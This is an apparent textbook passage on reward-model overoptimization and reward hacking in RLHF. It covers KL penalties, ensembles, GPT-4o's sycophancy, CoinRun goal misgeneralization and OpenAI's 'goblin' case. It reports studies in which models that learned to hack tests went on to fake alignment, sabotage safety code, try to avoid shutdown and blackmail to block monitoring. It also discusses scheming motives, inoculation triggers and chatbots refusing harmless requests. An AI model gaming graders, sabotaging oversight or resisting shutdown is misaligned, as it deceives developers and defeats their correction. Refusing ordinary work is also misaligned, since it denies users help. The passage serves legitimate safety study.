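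For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this peak gain, $\log M$ for 99.0%, $\sqrt{M}$ for 80.3% and $M$ for 57.1%. When the researchers added realistic noise that changed a third of the labels, $\log M$ fitted marginally better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ for that reward model. With exact labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better for the two larger reward models. Each fit uses only ten reward models, so the experiment is strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

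The study also left out the most dangerous errors. The researchers picked the best of the 8,192 responses, or reweighted them to imitate a KL-regularized policy, rather than training a policy by reinforcement learning. Such a sample would seldom include the rare styles that the reward model overrates and that a long training run might find.

Developers can't use the formula to set a KL limit directly, because nobody knows $p$ for a real reward model, and some of the KL divergence from reinforcement learning comes from changes that don't affect quality. The formula is more useful for comparing plans. If a developer has already found the KL divergence at which quality peaks, ten times as much data would raise that value by about 2.3 nats according to the formula, which is a small gain for the effort of collecting the data.

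### Watching a run

Developers therefore have to find the peak by measurement. Scores from the reward model used in training won't show it, even on new prompts. Lambert's *Over Optimization* contrasts overoptimization with overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on others. An overoptimized policy has learned to get high scores from the reward model, and it gets them on new prompts too.

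Developers can detect early that a policy is exploiting a reward model's errors by also scoring it with a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2022. According to Lambert, they split a preference dataset in half, trained one reward model on each half and used only the first to train the policy. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second. Developers can plot both scores against KL divergence during training and stop when the second score flattens.

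In the model of Aouad and colleagues, setting aside half of 300,000 comparisons lowers the ceiling by less than 3% when $p = 1$. Setting aside half is harder to justify for a small dataset, where the remaining comparisons might be too few to train a useful reward model.

The second reward model does not reveal errors that both models share because of the judges or a common base model, so people also have to rate new responses from the current policy. Raters can compare responses from two checkpoints without knowing which is which. About 400 independent comparisons estimate the newer checkpoint's win rate to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. If the newer checkpoint wins more often than the older one according to the reward model but less often according to the raters, training has probably passed the peak in response quality.

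Ratings of random responses may miss a fault that appears on only a few prompts, so it helps to choose some of them deliberately. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look for responses on which the starting policy and the reward model conflict. They sample several responses $y$ to each prompt $x$ and compute

$$\text{conflict}(x,y) = \left|\frac{r(x,y)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r} - \frac{\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)-\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}\right|$$

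The means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ come from the responses sampled for that prompt, which puts the reward model's scores and the policy's log-probabilities on one scale. A response whose score is 2 standard deviations above average and whose log-probability is 1 below average has a conflict of 3. A second measure compares how the two models rank all the responses to a prompt, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The method sends a prompt for review if the rankings agree too little and the average conflict is too high.

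A test of this used a safety-trained policy that had been trained on seven categories of harm and a smaller reward model that had been trained on eight, with only one category in common. In one case, the two disagreed about advice on secretly dumping toxic chemicals, a kind of harm that neither had been trained on. The policy gave the advice a low probability, but the reward model wrongly scored it highly.

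They then corrected the reward model on the conflicting examples, or on an equal number of random ones, and trained the policy by reinforcement learning. Another reward model and GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, supplied the corrections in place of people. The results below are for the strictest conflict threshold that the researchers report for each task.

| Examples corrected | Source of corrections | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) |
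|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Random | Reward model | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| Conflicting | Reward model | −2.90 | 3.36 |
| Random | GPT-4o | −1.46 | 1.06 |
| Conflicting | GPT-4o | −3.53 | 3.31 |

Choosing conflicting examples improved results regardless of which model supplied the corrections. This matters because a gold reward model produced the final scores, which would favor a policy corrected by a similar model. A stricter threshold selected fewer examples yet gave better results. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that severe conflicts are the most informative, but that can't explain all of the improvement, because random correction also worked best at the strictest threshold on both tasks, where it too used the fewest examples.

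A conflict does not show which model is wrong. The reward model may give a high score to an unlikely response because it is better than what the policy usually writes, and training is meant to make such responses more likely. Developers can use conflicts to decide which responses people should read first. During a run, they can also read the high-scoring responses whose probability has grown most since the start, because those show what the policy has learned to do to earn reward.

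### What a KL penalty controls

The most common control on exploitation is the KL penalty in the training objective. Gao and colleagues found that in their experiments the penalty acted like stopping training early. At the same KL divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score, but the penalized policy had a higher score from the reward model, so the penalty had widened the gap between apparent and real quality. Lambert states the opposite, that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence. The measurements support the comparison to early stopping, but Gao and colleagues had some evidence that their result depends on the training settings. Developers can test whether it holds for their own system by comparing policies trained with two penalty strengths at the same KL divergence.

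The penalty gives even less protection if errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an overestimate falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives a worthless kind of response a score of $t$, and the starting model's average score is 0. A policy that gives this response in a fraction $1/t$ of cases raises its average score by 1. The KL divergence this requires depends on how rare the response was under the starting model.

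| False score $t$ | KL divergence if the starting probability is $1/t^3$ | KL divergence if the starting probability is $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.002 nats | 1.00 nats |

In the heavy-tailed case on the left, the more extreme the error, the less the policy has to change to exploit it, so even a very strict KL limit would not prevent the exploitation. In the light-tailed case on the right, the KL divergence needed stays near 1 nat as errors become more extreme, and the policy could probably gain more by using that nat to improve its answers.

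This idea underlies the proof by Kwa and colleagues that heavy-tailed errors can leave a high-scoring policy no more useful than the starting model. They show that keeping only the responses that score above a high threshold fails in a similar way, so replacing the KL penalty with a filter doesn't solve the problem. They also argue informally that the common practice of adjusting the penalty to hold KL divergence at a target could make matters worse. Once the policy has reached that target, it can still raise its score by making rare exploits more extreme, and it may free up KL divergence for this by giving up some ordinary quality.

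Kwa and colleagues recommend bounding the reward, which rules out infinite exploits of this kind. In their tests of open reward models, the only doubtful result came from 30,000 sequences of random tokens, where an outlier could indicate a heavy tail. A chatbot seldom writes random tokens, so the reassuring results on ordinary text matter more, but samples of this size provide little information about responses rarer than about one in 10,000. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does with flawed rewards.

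A developer should use the KL penalty to slow or stop the policy's movement away from its starting model, and use independent ratings to decide where to stop. A low KL divergence means that the policy has changed little on average, but it may still have changed a lot on a few prompts.

### Ensembles and the errors their members share

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that score the same response. Developers can reward the policy with the average score. More cautiously, they can use the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. They hope that when one model overrates a response, another will not.

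If each of three reward models has a 10% chance of overrating a certain style, and their errors are independent, there is a 0.1% chance that all three overrate it. A policy trained on the lowest of the three scores can exploit the style only in that case. If the errors have a common cause, the chance that all three overrate the style may be as high as 10%, in which case the ensemble gives no more protection than a single reward model.

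In an extension of the gold-model setup of Gao and colleagues, cautious scoring by an ensemble of reward models reduced overoptimization even when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. But *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that the policy can still exploit errors that all the members share. The members agree on those errors, so there is no disagreement to reveal them.

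Ensemble members that differ only in their random starting values are likely to share many errors. Using different base models should remove some of these shared errors, but not the judges' own mistakes.

The bound of Aouad and colleagues suggests a further limit. It holds for any method of turning the comparisons into a reward, so in their model an ensemble trained on the same $M$ comparisons cannot raise the ceiling, only help a policy get closer to it and avoid the decline past the peak. Real base models also bring in knowledge from outside the preference data, which the mathematical model leaves out. That knowledge is another reason to vary the base models in an ensemble.

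Ensembles have also been disappointing for deciding where more human judgement is needed. When Ibarz and colleagues used disagreement within an ensemble to choose clips for comparison, the results were no better than with random clips, and updates to the reward model took longer. The conflict method beat random choice, perhaps because a policy and a reward model learn from different data and so share fewer errors than the members of an ensemble do. The two experiments differ too much to show whether this is the reason.

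### A failure that reached users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and then withdrew the update because the model had become sycophantic. Lambert gives the example of a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", which the model called "incredibly powerful" and encouraged. He notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour if they give too much weight to support and confidence, and too little to accuracy.

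If that is what happened, the reward model may have copied people's preferences accurately, and most of the controls above would have done little. A second reward model trained on the same kind of preferences would also have favoured agreement, as would every member of an ensemble. A stronger KL penalty would have reduced the flattery, but also every other change to the policy. Fresh ratings would not have revealed the problem if raters were asked only which answer they liked better. To detect it, evaluators would have needed to test successive checkpoints on prompts containing false or grandiose claims, and ask judges whether the replies were accurate and responsible.

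Other excesses can come from the developers' guidelines for collecting data. Some chatbots released in 2023 refused harmless requests, such as how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program). Lambert warns against blaming the training method alone, because the guidelines also determined how cautious the models became. To the extent that the developers asked for that caution in the guidelines, the policy was doing what they had requested, and stopping training earlier would have reduced the refusals without fixing their cause.

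The cause of the GPT-4o failure is harder to identify. OpenAI trains the models in ChatGPT on several reward signals, so one of them could have been faulty, or they could have been weighted badly. Every signal may also have favored a cautious reply to the self-declared prophet. In that case, the policy could have learned to agree with users on everyday prompts, where agreement did no harm, and then generalized this behavior to delusions. As with a jailbreak, scoring both a cautious reply and an agreeing one with the signals used in training would help to distinguish these explanations.

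## When the policy generalizes differently from the reward

If every signal used to train GPT-4o favored a cautious reply to the self-declared prophet, the policy failed even though its reward was correct in that case. Researchers can isolate this kind of failure by leaving out the reward model. In a video game, the program awards the points, so the reward-model gap is zero and any loss comes from what the policy learned.

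### A coin that was always on the right

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. One of them uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the character starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. The game generated the levels automatically, so the policy could not succeed by memorizing a route.

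The policy learned to finish these levels reliably. The researchers then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The policy generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

The training reward could not have prevented this, because getting the coin and going right earn the same points in every training level. If two reward functions agree on everything that happens in training, the algorithm receives the same numbers from both, so swapping one for the other cannot change which goal the policy learns. That depends instead on the network and the training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect the policy to learn whichever goal is easier, because it relies on simpler features or because the policy gets feedback on it more often.

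Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Their policy collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A simple script that kept moving right, with random jumps, collected it in 55.50% of levels because the coin often lay in its path. The policy's success rate is therefore little evidence that it was seeking coins and often failing to reach them. In one level, it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

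The remaining difference of 3.63 points is too large to be due to chance across 50,000 levels. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained policy may have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, an estimate of how often a policy would touch the coin if it couldn't see it. Their policy touched the coin more often than that, so the coin may have weakly influenced its behavior. With either baseline, an evaluator who looked only at the success rate would have badly overestimated how strongly the policy pursued the coin.

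### How much variation is enough

Langosco and colleagues then trained policies on mixtures of levels and found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of them greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. More random placement reduced it further. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that a policy trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

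The 2% result is striking because so little of the training reward depended on going for the coin. By Armstrong's count, a policy that ignores the coin still collects it in about 56% of randomized levels. If 2% of training levels are randomized, that policy loses 0.02 × 0.44, or about 0.9%, of the available reward. A developer watching the training score could easily overlook a loss that small, even though the same policy would lose 44% of the reward on fully randomized levels.

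Variation was less effective in another of their games, in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the policy went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers enlarged the area in which the cheese could appear during training, but the policy kept using location as a shortcut until the area was quite large. So no fixed amount of variation solves the problem in every game. Developers also have to know what to vary, which was easy in CoinRun because its designers had fixed the coin's position themselves.

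Armstrong and colleagues developed an algorithm to find the ambiguity automatically. It collects images from the new levels, without any rewards, and constructs two reward functions that both fit the training data but score the new images differently. A person then sees one high-scoring image for each function and chooses which is right. After further training on the chosen reward, the policy collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for a version that maximized the average of the two rewards without human input. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check these results.

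### Lost competence or a changed goal

A policy can also score badly in new situations because it no longer does anything sensible. Langosco and colleagues propose a way to distinguish this from a changed goal. They compare two explanations of a policy's path through a small grid. The policy may be heading for a particular square, which could be any accessible one, or it may be following an arbitrary rule with no goal.

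A policy that went to where the target used to be took a path that was about 8 million times as probable under the goal-directed explanation. Another policy, which had memorized its moves and got lost when its starting point changed, had an estimated 7% probability of being goal-directed. Both policies failed to reach the target, but only the first is a case of goal misgeneralization. This calculation quickly becomes infeasible in large environments, and it is hard to choose a sensible list of candidate goals.

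In another maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line. At test time the maze contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the policy went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Like the imagined agent that headed for red objects instead of doors, it followed colour rather than shape.

A policy can learn to pursue a proxy even when the proxy is not a perfect substitute for the reward. In a game with keys and chests, the policy earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests, the policy still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Keys may have been easier to learn from because the policy came across them more often than it earned a reward.

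Langosco and colleagues also looked at the *critic*, a second network that many reinforcement-learning algorithms train alongside the policy to predict future reward. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic still gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall, but the policy ran through the wall and kept going in all 114 cases. The critic had therefore learned to value the wall and the policy had learned to go right, although the game rewarded the coin.

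PPO, the algorithm in these experiments, also uses a critic when it trains a chatbot on a reward model. The policy, the critic and the reward model are all learned networks and can generalize differently, so an evaluator cannot infer the policy's goal by inspecting either of the other two.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

In CoinRun, the error came only from the policy. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which the reward was wrong and the policy then extended the error. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which had a system prompt specifying playful language and a dedicated training reward for that style. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. It rose again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore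 about 78 times as frequent per Nerdy response as per other response.

OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. This figure does not measure the size of the advantage, but even a small, steady advantage can make a habit grow, as in the earlier example of unearned points for praise. OpenAI does not say how it built the reward, so the case shows what a flawed grader can do, but not that preference training caused the flaw.

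OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as creature mentions became more common with the prompt, they also increased by nearly the same factor without it. For example, if the share of responses mentioning creatures rose from 1% to 4% with the prompt, it might rise from 0.02% to 0.08% without it. The same network produces both kinds of response, so a change that makes a word more likely in one context can easily make it more likely in another.

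It is harder to say whether the policy gap grew on ordinary prompts, because that depends on how the graders for those prompts scored creature words. If creature words didn't affect the scores, the habit didn't lower the policy's reward on those prompts, and the policy gap stayed at zero. In that case, the graders were also wrong, because they didn't penalize a tic that annoyed people.

The habit also reinforced itself, because OpenAI reuses some of its models' outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given responses. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, never launched with the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than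 GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI has since removed the reward, filtered the training data and added an instruction about creatures to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI notes that reused outputs can also enter preference data, where they could distort the next reward model.

This is OpenAI's own analysis and rests mostly on patterns in usage and training data. The two curves that rose together are good evidence of transfer, but OpenAI does not report an otherwise identical training run without the Nerdy reward. Such a run would show how much of the habit came from that reward.

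### Cheating on one task after learning it on another

A policy might also carry a habit of cheating into new situations, which could do more damage than a taste for goblins. Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (2024). They built eight sets of multiple-choice tasks that reward the wrong behaviour, and used four for training and four for testing. One training set rewarded agreement with a user's opinion. Another showed the model how many points each answer would earn. The test tasks included choosing code that passes a faulty test over code that solves the problem, and hiding an email that complained about the model.

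The grader was a fixed rule that gave each answer 1 or 0, not a learned model. For each prompt, the policy wrote five answers, with reasoning in a scratchpad that the grader ignored. The researchers fine-tuned the policy on the highest-scoring answers and repeated this 15 times. Reward hacking on the four unseen tasks became 2.6 times as frequent on average. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point on the email task to 19 points on the code task.

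The policy's reasoning also dealt more often with what the user believed and how the answer would be evaluated, as judged by another language model. Such reasoning is useful for cheating on many tasks, which could explain why the cheating spread, but separate tests are needed to show whether a policy is a reward-seeker.

The conditions of that training run favored spreading, since every prompt could be hacked and the hacks were easy. In a related experiment with ready-made answers, even training on honest ones made hacking more common in most settings, so part of the rise after training on ready-made answers may not come from learning to cheat.

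In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to train four models on harmless hacks, with no grader during training. The models then hacked in new settings and preferred less knowledgeable graders. GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in ways unrelated to grading, such as encouraging users to poison their husbands and trying to avoid shutdown. Researchers call this wider spread *emergent misalignment*.

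### From fooling tests to wider misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment can also follow reinforcement learning. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about some hacks, through extra training documents or its prompt. They then trained it on coding environments used in Anthropic's own training, where it earned reward by passing tests. Once the model had learned to cheat the tests, it also pretended to be aligned, reasoned about harmful goals and sabotaged safety research. In one evaluation, it tried to sabotage the code for detecting such behaviour 12% of the time.

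MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied ordinary RLHF with chat-style prompts. The model behaved well in chat-style evaluations but remained misaligned on agentic tasks. The reward was sound on chat-style prompts, and training on it corrected the policy mainly on prompts of that kind.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the basic effect with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution would fail. The policy could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs, and its prompt contained hints about these hacks. Their misalignment score averages ten measures. In one evaluation, the model can use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system, and in another it can frame a colleague for breaking the law.

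Misalignment rose as the policies began to hack. It did not rise in runs where the policy never learned to hack or where the loopholes were closed, so coding practice alone is unlikely to have caused it. However, the problems were impossible to solve honestly and the prompts pointed to the hacks, so the experiment shows that misalignment can rise after intensive cheating but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

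If hacks spread to other tasks, a grader's errors can cause far more cheating than their share of the training data suggests. Suppose a grader misjudges 5% of a policy's tasks, and the policy cheats on all of them. If it also starts cheating on a tenth of the rest, it cheats on 14.5% of its tasks, nearly three times as many. Most of that cheating is on tasks that the grader judges correctly.

### Better generalization of skill

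Policies trained by reinforcement learning often handle new situations better than policies that only imitate examples. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk and colleagues (2023) compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF that used a learned reward model. RLHF generalized better to new inputs, especially those that differed greatly from the training data, but its outputs were less varied.

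Chu, Zhai and colleagues found a similar advantage in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), where programs graded the answers. In one task, models learned an arithmetic card game under one rule for the value of face cards and were tested under another. What models learned through reinforcement learning carried over to the new rule, while models trained by imitation mostly memorized the old one.

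These results are reassuring about competence but less informative about goals, because the experiments tested whether a policy could still do the same task under new conditions. The CoinRun policy was also trained with reinforcement learning, and its skill at getting through levels carried over very well. A method that generalizes a useful skill further may also generalize a hack further, if its grader has rewarded one.

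### Asking for the hack during training

Developers who cannot repair a flawed grader can try to limit what the policy learns from it. In *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction requesting or permitting the hack to the training prompts, then remove it when the model is deployed. The policy still earns reward for hacking, but it learns to hack when the prompt requests or permits it.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this works because the instruction makes the hack less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. For example, suppose supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate a hacked answer that it gives with a probability of 1% under the normal prompt. The loss is 4.6, and one training step raises the answer's logit in proportion to 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. If an instruction to hack has already raised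 the probability to 60%, the loss is 0.5 and the logit rises in proportion to only 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.

The meaning of an instruction added to the training prompts can affect how a model generalizes. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on three narrow datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including one of insecure code. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the wider misalignment on all three, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour. On the insecure code, a placebo instruction that resembled a working one but did not mention the flaw had no such effect.

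Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tried to suppress the hack itself. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2 7B, only on solutions that hard-coded the answer to a visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote better code than before training, apparently because it still learned syntax and how to follow instructions. They recommend choosing the prompt that makes the model misbehave most before training. Across four settings, this measure correlated with how well a prompt worked at 0.57 to 0.90. Small changes in wording could still matter a great deal. In an experiment on sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

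The goblin case is consistent with this need for precision. The Nerdy prompt was present whenever the Nerdy reward applied, so it might have confined the habit to responses given under that prompt, as an inoculation prompt would. But it called for playful language, not goblins specifically. That may be why the habit spread beyond the prompt, although nobody has tested this explanation.

### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

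The first experiments used imitation, where developers choose the responses. In reinforcement learning, the instruction also changes which responses the policy tries. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports results for two small models whose rewards came from a program. Both hacked in nearly 100% of cases during training with a suffix that pointed to the loophole, but hardly at all without it.

In their impossible coding tasks, Jose and Stastny added instructions to the prompts that described hacking as acceptable. The resulting policies hacked, but their misalignment scores were close to those of policies that had never learned to hack. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found this technique, called inoculation, the most reliable of their remedies. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used it in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6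 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

Other results are less favourable. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, whose evaluations Jose and Stastny adapted, found no measurable benefit from inoculation on the models they tested. Africa and Holmes cite work by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. It isn't clear which differences between the models, tasks or prompts explain the mixed results, so developers need to measure the effect in their own training.

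Jose and Stastny also tried to give permission in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, because it helps developers find flaws. The model adopted this view under direct questioning, in debates and when judging its own hacks. But after learning to hack, the four runs trained on the documents had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without them. If the documents made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 126 chance of all four runs scoring higher than the other five.

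The documents had also made the model somewhat misaligned on the monitoring test before reinforcement learning, so they may have strengthened the link between hacking and bad behaviour that they were meant to break. The researchers used one model and a modest amount of text, and a larger effort might succeed. Still, a policy's statements about hacking are evidently a poor predictor of how learning to hack will change it.

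### What inoculation leaves behind

Inoculation usually hides a behaviour behind a prompt instead of removing it. Africa and Holmes fine-tuned three models with about 30 billion parameters on coding solutions that hard-coded the test answers. They used an English instruction as the inoculation prompt and mixed in clean examples. The table gives the percentage of the models' solutions that were hard-coded after fine-tuning.

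| Model | Trained without inoculation | Trained with inoculation | Inoculated, and user types the instruction | Before training, and user types the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 96.3 | 4.9 | 75.6 | 31.5 |
| Gemma | 98.5 | 5.3 | 80.1 | 96.9 |
| OLMo | 87.1 | 5.7 | 80.9 | 40.1 |

Inoculation removed nearly all of the hard-coding in normal use, but most of it returned when a user typed the instruction or something close to it. The inoculated Qwen and OLMo models obeyed that instruction far more often than they had before training. The same pattern appeared with broader misalignment after training on harmful advice or odd aesthetic preferences. Where the test was informative, typing the instruction produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time. According to earlier work that Africa and Holmes cite, even statements with a similar form but the opposite meaning can act as triggers.

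The paper's remedy is to inoculate with a new token that users cannot type. Typed instructions then produced hard-coding in 29.7% of cases for Qwen and 10.4% for OLMo, but still 73.7% for Gemma. The method failed on sycophancy, where the new token reduced Qwen's agreement with wrong answers only from 29.8% to 27.4%, while an English instruction had reduced it to 17.7%. An attacker with access to the model's weights could also recover part of the hidden misbehaviour in two of the three models.

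A competing method, gradient routing, sends what the model learns from flagged examples into separate parameters, then deletes those parameters. For OLMo, this held the hard-coding rate at 5% even when users asked for hard-coding, but only 49.9% of the model's solutions were correct, compared with 60.3% after English inoculation.

Wichers and colleagues report other drawbacks of inoculation. It made two of the six models they tested more willing to misbehave on request. In preliminary experiments, the protection seemed to weaken with longer training, perhaps because the model gradually came to ignore the instruction. Permission to hack can also make the policy discover hacks sooner during reinforcement learning.

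Inoculation leaves the grader's errors in place, and developers can use it only against errors they can describe. They could write an instruction for a known bias towards length or flattery, but not for an error nobody has found. These experiments used demonstrations or automatic tests, so they do not show how well inoculation works when the reward comes from a model trained on preferences.

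## Testing which goal the policy has learned

Whether a hacking habit spreads, and whether a better grader would stop it, depends on which goal the policy has learned. In the three-policy example, training scores couldn't show whether policy A had learned to favor flattery, as the reward model does, or to look for answers that the reward model overrates. These goals produce different behavior only when something changes. If developers corrected the reward model, a policy that favored flattery would keep flattering until further training removed the habit, while a policy that aimed for a high score, and knew of the correction, would stop at once.

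### Rival explanations for a high score

A policy that scores well may value what the designers meant the reward model to capture, or it may have adopted the reward model's actual judgements, errors included. It may be a reward-seeker, which flatters users only because it expects the grader to score flattery highly. Or it may have some other goal that correlated with high scores in training, as running to the right did in CoinRun. Policies of this last kind range from loose collections of habits to *schemers*, which score well because this helps them gain influence for a long-term aim of their own.

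Here, "goal" refers to behaviour, not to experience. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) attributes an objective to a model if the model behaves consistently with pursuing it in many settings, including some absent from its training. To tell which goal a policy has learned, an evaluator therefore has to find situations in which the possible goals would lead to different behaviour.

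| What the policy has learned | The grader is wrong and the policy can tell | Someone discloses a new grader bias | No grader is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended goal | Does the task properly, at the cost of a lower score | Ignores it | Behaves as before |
| The reward model's judgements, with their errors | Repeats the error | Ignores it | Repeats the error |
| To seek the grader's approval | Exploits the error | Adopts the favoured behaviour | Unclear: may act as if graded or fall back on other motives |
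| Habits that scored well | Repeats whichever habit the situation triggers | Ignores it | Keeps the same habits |
| To scheme for a long-term aim | Exploits the error if a high score is useful | Adopts the behaviour if that is useful | Pursues its own aim if it expects to succeed |

Telling the policy about a new bias in the reward model is the most informative test for reward-seeking, because training has never rewarded the policy for the behaviour that the bias favours. The test doesn't distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer, since both have a reason to please the grader. It also doesn't show whether a policy has absorbed the reward model's standards or only learned a few habits. To test that, an evaluator can look for unfamiliar responses that the reward model overrates. A policy that has absorbed the standards should favour those responses too, while one that has only learned a few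 habits should not.

### What training selects for

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioral selection model* in December 2025 to predict which motives will control a policy after training. They treat motives as competing for influence, and call a motive *fit* if the actions it causes during training make it more likely to drive the policy's behaviour in deployment. In their example, a policy writes code and receives a reward for passing tests plus a score from a reward model.

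In a hypothetical example, passing the tests earns 1 point, but on 10% of tasks the tests are faulty and reject a correct solution. The reward model adds 0.7 for a frank account of the work and 0.8 for an overconfident one.

| Motive | Behaviour in training | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Solves the problem and reports frankly | 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 |
| Reward-seeking | Passes every test and sounds sure | 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8 |
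| Scheming | The same, for the sake of later influence | 1.8 |
| Patchwork of habits | Solves problems, rigs tests that still fail, sounds sure | 1.8 |

The intended goal comes last only because the graders are wrong. It would tie with the others if the tests were sound and overconfidence earned no bonus. Developers can also raise its score by changing the instructions. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, notes that inoculation prompting can make aligned motives nearly as fit as the alternatives. If the instructions in the example permitted rigging faulty tests, a policy that follows instructions would earn 1.7 and still report frankly.

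The effect of a 0.2-point difference in reward depends on the KL penalty weight and the starting model. If one motive had to govern every task and the KL penalty weight were 0.1, the odds of reward-seeking over the intended goal would be $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7, times as high in the optimal policy as in the starting model. If the starting model's odds were 100 to 1 in favour of the intended goal, the optimal policy's would still be about 14 to 1 in favour of it.

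But a policy can act on different motives in different tasks. Where the tests are correct, sounding confident gains only 0.1 points, which multiplies its odds by 2.7. Where the tests are faulty, rigging them and sounding confident gains 1.1 points, which multiplies the odds by $e^{11}$, or about 60,000. Training therefore pushes hardest towards cheating on the tasks with faulty tests. The policy could end up working honestly on most tasks and cheating where the tests are faulty, with no single aim behind both, so a mix of motives may be enough to explain a high reward.

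Fitness also differs from reward, because cheating can earn a policy a high reward in training but lower its chance of deployment if developers discard any policy that fails a private set of checks. Redwood Research uses *fitness-seeker* for any policy that aims to be selected or aims at something that leads directly to selection. One kind is a reward-seeker, and another aims to have each action reinforced, regardless of the rest of the task. A third kind, an *influence-seeker*, aims to be the version that developers deploy, even if that means giving up reward.

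The fittest motives produce nearly the same behaviour in training, so other factors must determine which one the policy learns. Redwood Research argues that a single goal has an advantage because training reinforces it in every task, but reinforces a narrow habit only where the habit applies. A schemer also has to reason that a high score will serve its later plans. If that extra reasoning is never useful in training, it may fade, turning the schemer into a fitness-seeker. Both arguments are plausible, but neither includes an estimate of the size of the effect. A narrow habit also has an advantage, because a policy can find it by trial and error without knowing anything about graders.

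### Reward as a shaper of habits

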